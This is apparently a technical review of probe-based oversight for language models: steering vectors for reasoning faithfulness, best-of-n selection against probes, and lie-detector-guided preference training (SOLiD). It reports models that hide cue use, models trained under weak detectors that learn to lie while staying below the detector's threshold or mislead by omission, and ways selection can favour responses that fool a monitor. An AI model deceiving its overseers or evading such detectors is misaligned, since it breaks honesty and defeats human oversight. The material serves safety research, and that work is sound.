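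The type of mistake mattered a good deal on Qwen. Replacing the prior step rescued 7 traces and broke 1 when the mistake was a wrong unit, but rescued 2 and broke 4 when it was a confused percentage. An operator could in principle choose how to respond based on the type of mistake, but would need a second classifier to identify it. The evidence for doing this is also limited, because each of these groups had only 9 to 16 traces.

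The probe initially flagged 96% to 100% of corrupted traces. After the model replaced the prior step, the probe flagged only 32% to 39%, but accuracy did not rise by a similar amount. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal the probe detects does not directly cause the wrong answers. A simpler possible explanation is that these models usually failed the problem even with a clean context. In either case, an operator who watched only the probe would have overestimated how much the answers improved.

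These interventions would have two further drawbacks in real use. Branch-and-pick used about ten times as much compute as ordinary generation at the rate these probes fired. Every trace in the Qwen comparison also contained a mistake, whereas most traces in ordinary traffic do not, so many interventions would be applied to responses that didn't need correcting.

### Adding a vector to the activations

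To steer a model, the operator picks a layer and replaces the residual-stream vector h there, usually at every token the model generates:

h ← h + λv

Here v is a fixed direction and λ sets the strength. Later layers compute from the changed vector, and attention carries the change forward to later tokens.

The usual way to build v is by difference of means, which Goodfire also used for its reward-hacking direction. To make a model mention the hints it follows, researchers would use:

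v = (mean of h where the response mentions the hint) − (mean of h where it does not)

For example, if each vector had two numbers instead of thousands, averages of (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) would give v = (1.5, 0), so steering would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, but v still includes any unintended differences between them, such as length or topic.

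Steering also interferes with the probe. If the probe reads the layer that the operator steers, its total before the sigmoid becomes

w·(h + λv) + b = (w·h + b) + λ(w·v)

The last term is the same for every response. When v points away from whatever the probe detects, the score improves by a fixed amount even if the model writes the same words. A better score from a steered model is therefore no evidence that steering worked, and researchers have to judge the output another way.

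Steering may also work poorly along a direction that a probe can read. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) reports that steering along the axis that encoded a model's beliefs about a problem left its final solutions unchanged. Steering strength matters too. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that silently override the document they are supposed to work from, a different kind of unfaithfulness from leaving out a reason. Steering Gemma-3-27B raised the share of faithful responses from 76% to 93% on 100 cases. In a finer sweep of steering strengths on a smaller set, the effect peaked and then collapsed at about twice the best strength.

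### Whether steering for faithfulness carries over

An operator rarely knows which hidden influence to expect, so a steering vector that worked only for the hint it was built for would be of little use. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how well such vectors generalise. They gave three open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The four hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an XML tag, a piece of grading code, and a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). GPT-5-nano judged whether the models' reasoning mentioned the hint.

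They built v in four ways. The first took the difference of means over the model's own responses. The second did the same subtraction on template sentences that mentioned or ignored the cue, which needs no labelled responses. The third used gradient descent to find a vector that raised the probability of chosen sentences mentioning the specific cue. The fourth did the same with sentences that only expressed an intention to consider any hints in the problem.

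Steering worked reliably on only the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. The effect on Gemma-3 4B was close to zero, and on Qwen-3.5 9B it was small and inconsistent. With the professor cue, the results for the 12B model were:

| Questions | Started mentioning the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points |

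The percentages are shares of all responses. On GPQA, steering changed the behaviour in more than a third of responses, but the change was in the wrong direction nearly as often as in the right one.

Where steering worked at all, a vector built for one cue did about as well on a second cue as the vector built for that second cue, and the same was true across datasets. On MMLU, all four ways of building v gave gains of 24 to 28 points. Across datasets, the effect of a transferred vector correlated at 0.97 with how well steering worked in the setting where Nguyen and colleagues applied the vector, but at only 0.22 with how well it worked in the setting where they built it. Shared noise inflates the 0.97 figure because both quantities use the same questions and unsteered responses. Controlling for this lowered the correlation, but the pattern held.

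This is encouraging for an operator who can't list every possible cue in advance, although all four cues were explicit additions to the prompt. It does not help predict where steering will work. Across the four GPQA cues, how well a probe could detect that the model would mention the cue was unrelated to how well steering worked. For Gemma-3 12B, steering had the smallest effect on the cue with the best probe.

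The directions of the vectors do not explain the transfer either. The vectors from gradient descent were almost perpendicular to those from the difference of means (absolute cosines of at most 0.04), yet they changed behaviour by similar amounts. So there may be no single "faithfulness direction", since several unrelated vectors can make a model more likely to mention a cue.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the steering layer separately for each setting, using probes that fitted their training data perfectly but often did poorly on new data. Some of the difference between MMLU and GPQA could therefore come from the choice of layer. The effect changed little as the steering strength went from 2.5 to 7.5, so the experiment does not show at what strength it begins or breaks down.

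### More disclosure or more reliance

A rise in mentions could be a bad sign, because steering might draw the model's attention to the cue and make it follow the cue more often as well as mention it more. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues measured cue use and hidden cue use separately. They counted a response as using the cue if it chose the cued option, and defined hidden cue use as the share of those responses whose reasoning never mentions the cue.

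In Gemma-3 12B, pooled over the four cues on GPQA, cue use barely changed, from 71% before steering to 70% after, while the share of those uses that were hidden fell from 48% to 42%. On MMLU with the professor cue, cue use rose slightly from 32% to 35%, and the hidden share fell from 31% to 5%, or from roughly 16 hidden uses to 3 on about 160 test questions. These results are consistent with the model disclosing the cue's influence more often while still being influenced by it.

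On MMLU, responses that used the cue without mentioning it fell from about 10% of the total (31% of 32%) before steering to about 2% afterwards. Concealed uses therefore account for only about 8 points of the 26-point headline gain. The rest came from responses that mentioned the professor and chose another option. Such a mention can be honest, as when a model notes the professor's view and rejects it, or it can be a remark about something that played no part in the answer. On GPQA with the same cue, concealed use barely changed (39% to 37%), and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the extra mentions there may be of the second kind.

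They infer from the final answer whether the model used the cue. A model can pick the cued option by its own mistake, though this was probably uncommon, because the cued option accounted for 76% to 87% of all errors. The measure also misses cases where the cue affects the reasoning without deciding the answer. Overall use could have stayed stable even if steering created reliance on the cue in some questions and removed it in others. Running each steered question again without the cue, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did for unsteered ones, would test reliance more directly.

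Whether a response mentions a cue is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since it compresses a large computation into a short text. Many responses that failed this kind of test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. Steering is therefore likely to add some disclosures to reasoning that was already a fair account of how the model reached its answer.

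Steering had modest side effects. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 7 points for Gemma-3 12B, the setting where steering helped most, and degenerate responses, such as endless repetition, became 2 to 3 points more common on average.

### Comparing reported success rates

Nguyen and colleagues extended work by Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), who reported in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* that steering recovered up to 46% of unfaithful reasoning with collateral effects below 5%. That figure is not directly comparable with the gains of 6 and 26 points, because Occhipinti and colleagues counted only responses that were unfaithful to begin with, while Nguyen and colleagues counted all responses and subtracted the ones that got worse.

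With Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, 45% of responses left out the professor cue before steering. After steering, 22% of all responses started to mention it, a recovery rate of 49% (22/45) among those that had left it out. The net gain was only 6 points, because 16% of all responses stopped mentioning the cue. The recovery rate doesn't include these losses, so it needs to appear with the collateral rate. Occhipinti and colleagues report low collateral effects, which suggests that their steering did not have this problem.

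*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) measures faithfulness by comparing a model's explanation with its internal activations. The models answered two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from, and then explained their answers. Each explanation had to name the answer to the first step, here Ingmar Bergman. The researchers used a tool that describes activations in words to check whether the same name appeared in the model's internal states while it was answering. If it did, they counted the explanation as faithful.

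The vector v is the difference between the mean activations for faithful and unfaithful explanations. Adding it with λ = 1, in layers where faithfulness was reasonably easy to detect, made 8.7% to 11.1% of the unfaithful explanations faithful in three sizes of Gemma-2. In one example, steering changed the linguist named in an explanation from Morris Halle to Noam Chomsky, whose name was already in the activations. Steering against a direction for hallucination did nearly as well (8.5% to 10.0%), and steering against one for deception did about half as well or less (3.9% to 4.5%). A lie detector's direction may therefore be less useful for this kind of steering, since most unfaithful explanations here were probably not attempts to deceive.

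About nine in ten unfaithful explanations remained unfaithful. Also, the success test shows only that the bridge was present inside the model, not that it produced the answer.

### Changing how the model reasons

Changing the computation can also make it match the text. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that models often write reasoning steps that don't contribute to the answer, including steps where they appear to check themselves. Steering a model along a direction that the paper identifies could make it follow a written step internally or disregard it. An operator could use this to make a model act on a check it would otherwise ignore, but a model that follows its written steps more closely will also follow the wrong ones.

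Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, instead tried to remove checks that add nothing. Vitenko made the steering vector by editing a natural language autoencoder's descriptions, as in the test above that changed "reward" to "penalty". The edits were made at 35 points in one solved problem, each just before the model expressed doubt about its work. At each point, Vitenko replaced the description's last paragraph, which predicts the coming text, with a prediction that the solution would continue. Vitenko then averaged the resulting activation differences into one vector and added it at paragraph breaks in other problems.

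On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, steering shortened Qwen3-1.7B's output by 45.8% and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Instructing the model to be concise shortened its output on GSM8K by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy, so an operator should try a prompt before building a steering vector.

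Reasoning that looks redundant can still improve the answer. Vitenko let the model think until four forced answers in a row agreed, then compared several ways to proceed. Returning the agreed answer immediately gave accuracy 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue as normal. Boppana and colleagues had shown that a model's answer can be readable long before its reasoning ends, but Vitenko's result suggests that cutting the reasoning off on that basis can reduce accuracy, at least on mathematics problems with a small model.

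Vitenko also tried using a probe to decide when to steer. At each paragraph break, the probe predicted whether the model was about to start a check that would correct a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.84. When it predicted one, the system paused steering for a few paragraphs. This did no better than pausing equally often at random. Accuracy was 1.0 point lower, a difference within the noise, and the saving in length dropped from 29.5% to 20.1%. The rarity of useful checks probably contributed. Only 1.8% of the model's bouts of doubt corrected an answer, so a probe of this quality would raise many false alarms for each useful check it caught.

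Pushing the model towards more doubt didn't help either. Steering gently in that direction nearly doubled the number of paragraphs that expressed doubt, with no clear change in accuracy. At full strength, more than half of the outputs hit the length limit.

### Selection without training

Steering and resampling leave the model's weights unchanged, so the next conversation starts with the same model that the probe was trained to read. Training the model to satisfy the probe would repeatedly adjust the weights in whatever direction improves the score, so small ways of fooling the probe can accumulate. One reason Nguyen and colleagues give for seeking run-time methods is that training for faithfulness can teach a model to hide relevant information.

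Branch-and-pick still exerts optimisation pressure, because it uses the probe to choose what the user gets. The general method is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses, score each one, and keep the best. The kept responses follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones, and researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(new probability / old probability), over responses from the new distribution

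It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for best-of-n

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The limit is 0.64 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) for n = 4 and 2.50 for n = 32.

The formula follows from ranking the model's responses by score. If no two responses tie, each has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of responses that score worse. An ordinary response is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the best of n samples, ln u averages −1/n, so the logarithm averages ln n − (n − 1)/n.

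Beirami and colleagues showed that this expression, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper limit. Their example uses a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a score that is higher for 1. Selection can at most make the model always output 1, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes. With n = 32, the formula gives 2.50. The formula is close to exact when every individual response is rare, which is usually true of long passages of text.

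The KL divergence is an average, so it reveals little about rare responses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives limits for other measures. Swapping the two distributions makes the divergence sensitive to ordinary responses that selection almost eliminates. The limit is then n − 1 − ln n, which is 1.6 for n = 4 and 27.5 for n = 32.

The most useful limit for a probe is that best-of-n can't make any kind of response more than n times as likely as before, since nuⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive in a way that the probe scores as truthful, best-of-4 raises that to at most four in 10,000. Goel and colleagues allowed up to three choices among four candidates in a single trace, so the limit there would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times the likelihood under the distributions they sampled from.

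That is little protection when such responses are more common. Suppose that 80% of a model's responses are truthful, 19% are deceptive and look deceptive to the probe, and 1% are deceptive but look more truthful than anything else. If the operator always keeps the response that looks most truthful, the results are:

| Samples (n) | Upper limit on KL (nats) | Kept responses that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
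| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4.1% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 7.7% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 27.5% |

A few samples help a lot, because at least one of them is usually truthful. With more samples, one is more likely to belong to the 1% that fools the probe, and the operator always selects that one. At n = 32 the operator does worse than with no selection, although the average probe score has improved at every step.

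*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. It proves that for best-of-n, under mild conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. Some imperfect scores have no such threshold. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is wrong by the same amount for every response still ranks them correctly, so taking more samples does no harm. The harm comes from errors concentrated among the highest-scoring responses.

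An operator might instead use the lie detector as a filter and then pick the response with the highest helpfulness score among those that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses how errors in the filter and the score combine. The filter wrongly passes some bad responses, and one of them is picked if errors in the helpfulness score put it on top. A filter that looks safe on its own can therefore do badly if the bad responses it misses tend to get high helpfulness scores.

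The protection against training pressure ends when someone trains a model on the corrected outputs, which is a common practice. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers fine-tuned it on best-of-n outputs, and that several later methods train a model to imitate best-of-n directly. Training on steered outputs can also build the effect of steering into the weights. After Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on correct solutions it had written while steered, its unsteered output was 33.2% shorter on a mixed set of problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions shortened output by only 0.2%, so the change came from the steering.

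The n-fold limit does not hold across repeated rounds. If a model learned to reproduce its best-of-4 outputs exactly, a second round of best-of-4 would be equivalent to best-of-16 on the original model, and a third to best-of-64. In the example above, the share of responses that fool the probe would grow from 1% to 4% after one round, 15% after two, and 47% after three.

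## Using a probe to decide which training examples get expert review

Training a model on responses that a probe has selected can build the probe's mistakes into the weights. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) instead used a lie detector only to choose which responses an expert would review, then trained the model on the reviewers' preferences. Depending on the settings, the trained model was either mostly honest or lied in nearly every response while staying below the detector's threshold.

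### Experts for flagged responses, cheap reviewers for the rest

Developers often train language models on preferences. Reviewers compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. This can reward deception, because a reviewer who doesn't notice that a response is false may prefer it to an honest one that admits a problem. Thorough checking is expensive. *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025) suggests that closely checking the transcript of one AI coding session for deception could cost thousands of dollars.

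The method is called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), and it has four steps:

1. Experts label a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a lie detector on the model's activations for those responses.
2. The detector scores every response in a much larger set.
3. Experts review the responses that the detector flags, and cheap reviewers handle the rest.
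4. The developer trains the model on the resulting preferences.

Training never uses the detector's score as a reward, so the score affects the model only through the reviewers' preferences. Cundy and Gleave point out that a developer who gives ordinary reviewers a probe-based alarm is doing much the same thing, except that one group acts as both the ordinary and the expert reviewers.

For their experiments, they built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each example has a system prompt containing several facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a faulty filter has led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and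 mentions a 12% rise in usage.

Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to build the detector, 5% for the final evaluation and the other 58,500 for preference training. The detector was a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's middle-layer activations at the last token of the response, and it had an AUROC of 0.993. They varied its true positive rate by moving the threshold.

The reviewers were simulated. A truthful response had a reward of 1, a lie that the detector missed had 2, and a lie that it flagged had −1. The chance that a reviewer preferred the lie to the truth was

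P(lie preferred) = e^(lie's reward) / (e^(lie's reward) + e^(truth's reward))

The probability that a reviewer prefers an undetected lie to the truth is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%. For a detected lie, it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹), or 12%. The paper gives 5% for the detected lie, which doesn't follow from its rewards. The formula gives 5% when a detected lie is compared with an undetected one, but every pair in DolusChat has one truth and one lie, so the figure may be a mistake. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, reports that reviewers prefer the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time, which agrees with 12%.

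### Learning from fixed pairs or from the model's own samples

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses to produce a reference model. They then continued training from it with one of two algorithms.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the fixed pairs in the dataset. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it reduces

loss = −ln sigmoid(β [ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

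Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the reference model's probability, and β controls how close π stays to π₀. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The model generates no responses during this training, so it gets no feedback on responses outside the dataset.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) learns from the model's own samples. It needs a reward model, a second network trained on the preference pairs to score any response. For each prompt, the model being trained (the policy) writes eight responses, the reward model scores them, and each response gets an advantage:

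advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose seven responses are truthful and score 1, while the eighth is an undetected lie and scores 2. The lie has an advantage of 2.65, and each truthful response has an advantage of −0.38. One undetected lie is therefore enough to move the policy towards that kind of lie, and the next round of samples will probably contain more lies like it.

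### How often the trained models lied

GPT-4o judged whether each trained model's responses were deceptive. It read the facts in the system prompt, so its verdict did not depend on the probe, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Three of the trained models show the range of results:

| Training | TPR of the detector used for labelling | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
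| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave deceptive responses to 22% of these prompts, often when the prompt described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie. The second and third models were therefore more honest than the original model, while the first was far less honest.

With GRPO, the deception rate was below 25% when the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was above 80%, but it jumped to over 85% once the TPR fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the TPR fell. It stayed under 25% at realistic TPRs and never exceeded 65%, even with the weakest detectors.

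Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO mostly learned how often reviewers preferred lies overall. That rate falls linearly from 73% when the detector catches no lies to 12% when it catches all of them (the paper gives 5%), so it is 23% at a TPR of 82%. The DPO model in the table lied somewhat less often than that. It had apparently not learned to choose lies that the detector would miss, which is difficult with only one pair of responses per prompt.

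DPO's limited exploration also has a drawback. Cundy and Gleave note that DPO usually produces less capable models than methods that train a model on its own samples. DolusChat has no measure of quality apart from honesty, so the experiments can't show how much usefulness a developer would lose by choosing DPO.

### Why lying persisted when it should not have paid

The rewards make it possible to work out when lying ought to stop. Suppose a model lies in every response without regard to the detector. The detector flags a share of the lies equal to its TPR, so the average reward is

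TPR × (−1) + (1 − TPR) × 2 = 2 − 3·TPR

A truthful response gets a reward of 1, so indiscriminate lying gets less reward on average than telling the truth once the true positive rate (TPR) exceeds one third. The threshold was similar in the simulated preferences, where reviewers preferred the lie less than half the time, averaged over detected and undetected lies, once the TPR passed 38%.

GRPO models kept lying even when the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was about 70%. At that rate, indiscriminate lying would have earned an average reward of −0.1, so these models must have been telling lies that the detector caught less often than the ones in the dataset. If the detector flags fewer than a third of the policy's own lies, lying still earns more reward than honesty, however well the detector does on other examples. Cundy and Gleave found that the policies' lies almost always scored below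 the threshold used in training.

An undetected lie earns 2 at any TPR, so a better detector doesn't remove the incentive. It does leave the reward model fewer examples from which to learn what an undetected lie looks like:

| TPR | Average reward for indiscriminate lying | Undetected lies among 58,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.0 | about 39,000 |
| 57% | 0.3 | about 25,000 |
| 70% | −0.1 | about 17,600 |
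| 90% | −0.7 | about 5,900 |
| 99% | −1.0 | about 600 |

To test this explanation, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model directly on the reward values instead of the noisy preferences. This task was easier and should have required fewer examples. As expected, GRPO then needed a better detector to produce honest models, with a TPR above about 75% instead of 60%. The size of that shift is uncertain because elsewhere they put the threshold for the ordinary reward model at 70% or 75%.

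The number of examples may not be the whole explanation. At a TPR of 70%, the second reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies, and the policy's deception rate was about 90%. At a TPR of 88%, those figures were about 35% and 25%. Cundy and Gleave consider the fall in deception too large to come from recognition alone.

If the explanation is even partly right, the safe TPR depends on the reward model and the amount of data. A reward model that needs fewer examples could learn from the undetected lies at a TPR that now looks safe, and a developer with ten times as much data would have ten times as many undetected lies at the same TPR.

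### What the KL penalty does

GRPO doesn't maximise reward alone. It also charges the policy for moving away from the reference model, in proportion to the KL divergence between them:

objective = reward − β × KL

Developers usually add this KL penalty to keep the text fluent. In these experiments, it also helped keep the models honest. At a TPR of about 68%, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut deception from a peak of 95% to about 25%.

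The size of the effect is plausible given the objective, which is maximised by multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescaling. The reward for an undetected lie is 1 higher than for the truth, so the odds of an undetected lie relative to the truth are multiplied by e^(1/β). Suppose the reference model produces one undetected lie for every 20 truthful responses. With β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4 and the share of lies rises to 27%. With β = 0.1, the value Cundy and Gleave normally used, the factor is about 22,000 and nearly every response is a lie. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the learned reward model has its own scale, so the calculation only shows why a modest change in β can matter so much.

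It also shows that the penalty depends on a reference model that seldom lies, because it only preserves that model's habits. When the detector's true positive rate was about 91%, changing β had much less effect on honesty, presumably because there were few undetected lies for the reward model to score highly. With β close to zero, the policy produced nearly identical, formulaic responses that evaded the detector. Changing β barely affected DPO models.

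A strong penalty limits useful learning as well as deception. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of frontier reasoning models would accept one, because those developers have been using lower and lower values of β.

Lies from the model trained at a TPR of 57% scored below the training threshold but, more encouragingly for auditors, many scored well above truthful responses. An operator could have caught many of them by lowering the threshold and accepting more false positives. Their labels came from the original model's activations on fixed text, so the reward never depended on the policy's own activations. Training could favour responses with different wording, but it put no direct pressure on the policy to represent its lies differently.

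### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy ended up about equally far from its reference model. At a TPR of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. This decline with model size was clear in Llama at TPRs of 80% and above, and in Qwen at 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below.

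Cundy and Gleave had found no clear trend with size, but they had tested only three models, of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the results varied a lot between runs. Noise can easily hide a trend over an eightfold range of sizes even if it shows up over a 400-fold range, so the two findings don't conflict. The earlier comparison also counted all deceptive responses, while the later one counted only those that the detector missed.

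The 14% figure is less precise than the trend. It comes from one training run evaluated on 200 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points in either direction. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected if its score was below 0.999, whatever threshold they had used in training. In the 2025 experiments, a threshold of 0.999 caught only about 80% of lies, so a detector set to a TPR of 99% would probably have flagged some of the lies in the 14%.

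Larger models may also look better because they start out more honest. Before training, the smallest models gave deceptive responses to around 80% of the prompts, partly because they invented facts, while the largest did so for fewer than 20%. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, Hollinsworth and colleagues could not tell whether the reference model's deception or the reward model's preference for undetected lies mattered more, although some groups were too small for a useful comparison. At TPRs of 80% and below, larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies, as Cundy and Gleave had feared, but the greater honesty of the larger reference models compensated for this.

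However, with a TPR of at least 90%, the larger policies trained with SOLiD ended up with less undetected deception than their reference models. For the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llamas, the researchers also trained a new probe on the policies' own activations and found the same rates of undetected deception within error, so the low rates were not an artefact of using a probe built for the original model. The new probe was also no better at catching the remaining lies.

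The later study, whose judge was stricter about omissions and euphemisms, suggests that the 2025 deception rates may be too low. On 200 responses from one policy trained at a TPR of 70%, the 2025 judging prompt labelled 57.5% as deceptive and the new one labelled 74%. The labels differed on 33 responses, and a person who read those without seeing either label agreed with the new label on 28. Policies trained under this kind of pressure often mislead by omission, so an evaluation that looks only for false statements tends to overrate their honesty.

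### The cost of false alarms

In SOLiD, a false positive sends an honest response to an expert. False positives don't spoil the training labels, but they can use up the savings that justify the method. In a summary of the scaling study, Hollinsworth and colleagues give false positive rates for detectors set to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat. Some detectors were trained on DolusChat itself, and others on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie (for example, as a company's spokesperson), or on TrueFalseFacts, a set of simple true and false statements.

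| Model family | Detector's training data | FPR | Expert reviews per 100,000 honest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 300 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 1,900 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 3,700 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 14,000 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 43,000 to 67,000 |

If each review takes ten minutes, the first row would take 50 hours of expert time and the upper end of the last row would take more than 11,000 hours.

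Policies trained with the transferred detectors were about as honest as those trained with matched ones, especially at high TPRs and in larger models. But Hollinsworth and colleagues knew which DolusChat responses were lies, so they could measure each detector's TPR on the new data. A developer who borrows a detector because the new task has no labels can't measure it. A threshold that catches 90% of lies in MASK might catch 60% elsewhere, and with GRPO that could produce a deceptive model. The developer therefore still needs some expert labels from the new task.

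A detector's accuracy depends on which model wrote the text as well as on the subject. DolusChat's responses came from frontier models, whereas developers often train a model on its own responses. When Hollinsworth and colleagues applied a detector trained on the frontier models' text to responses written by Llama 8B, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high TPRs, which would mean over 50,000 needless reviews per 100,000 truthful responses. Training the detector on the model's own text largely solved this for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where false positives stayed low up to a TPR of 90%.

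The researchers trained the detectors on the models' own lies, most of which they got by instructing the models to deceive. The detectors separated these lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but they flagged only 9% of the lies that the 8-billion-parameter model told without instruction, and only 2% of those told by the 70-billion-parameter model. For a detector that catches 9% of lies, the formula above gives indiscriminate lying a reward of 1.7, compared with 1 for honesty.

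Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detectors are broken, because the uninstructed lies were subtle. Several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did, so some may not have been lies. Their judge agreed with a human on 86% of a sample of 50 responses, and it would be most likely to err on borderline cases like these. Still, a developer would be using SOLiD to prevent this kind of deception, and the high TPRs in the experiments come mostly from instructed lies. Anthropic also describes earlier tests of lie detectors as discouraging, citing *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025), which found that detectors fail to generalise from one type of lie to another.

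A developer could instead spend the same expert time on responses chosen at random. If a share f of N responses are lies, and training the detector takes n of them, Cundy and Gleave calculate that SOLiD needs

expert labels = n/f + N × [TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f)]

The first term is the cost of finding enough lies to train the detector. The rest is the cost of reviewing its flags. With N = 120,000 and a TPR of 80%, their three scenarios are:

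| Share of lies (f) | Lies used to train the detector (n) | FPR | Expert labels | Reward for lying if experts check at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 1% | 54,600 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1% | 40,680 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 300 | 5% | 18,000 | 1.55 |

Under SOLiD, the reward for indiscriminate lying is −0.4 in all three scenarios. In the first row, experts see so many responses that random checking also gives honesty a higher reward than lying. Random checking barely does so in the second row and fails to in the third. (The last column is calculated from the paper's formula. The paper prints −0.29, 0.24 and 1.475, but these values put the same scenarios above and below 1.) SOLiD's advantage is therefore greatest when lies are rare and the developer uses a cheaper, less accurate detector. The comparison assumes that the model doesn't adapt to the detector, but GRPO models did adapt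 at lower TPRs.

### Rejecting flagged responses without review

SOLiD-Defer uses experts only to train the detector. Any response the detector flags gets a reward of −1, whether or not it is a lie. In the first scenario above, this would eliminate 48,600 expert reviews and leave only the 6,000 labels needed to build the detector.

False positives now affect the model, because they punish honest responses. Telling the truth earns, on average,

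(1 − FPR) × 1 + FPR × (−1) = 1 − 2·FPR

Indiscriminate lying still earns 2 − 3·TPR, so honesty earns more when the TPR is above (1 + 2·FPR)/3. This threshold is 34% at an FPR of 1%, almost the same as before, and 67% at an FPR of 50%.

In the first tests, Cundy and Gleave found that SOLiD-Defer produced mostly honest models at TPRs of 80% to 90%, but deception rose again above 90%, where false positives became common. One policy trained at a TPR of 95% was much more deceptive than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggested that the false positives had given the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to.

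Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this increase. In their experiments, SOLiD-Defer left 10% to 20% of responses deceptive and undetected at TPRs of 90% and above, about the same as the full method. The two methods performed similarly even with a detector taken from MASK that wrongly flagged around half of the honest responses from Llama 8B at a TPR of 99%. This is consistent with the calculation above, since 99% is far above the 67% limit. Hollinsworth and colleagues are more cautious in their summary, where they warn that many false positives could make SOLiD-Defer worse than the full method. One unusual policy in 2025 is weak evidence of a problem, but the later tests covered only one task, and Hollinsworth and colleagues could only guess why so many wrong labels did so little harm.

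A low rate of deception may also not reveal other damage from training. SOLiD-Defer gives a truthful response −1 instead of 1 if the detector flags it, so it could discourage some honest answers. Neither study measured this, or the effect of training on the models' other abilities. In the full method, experts check every flagged response, so the developer can see a rise in false alarms during labelling. With SOLiD-Defer, the developer would have to send experts a random sample of flagged responses to see it. Under either method, detecting a fall in the TPR would also require experts to check a sample of unflagged responses.

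## Using probe scores as a reward in training

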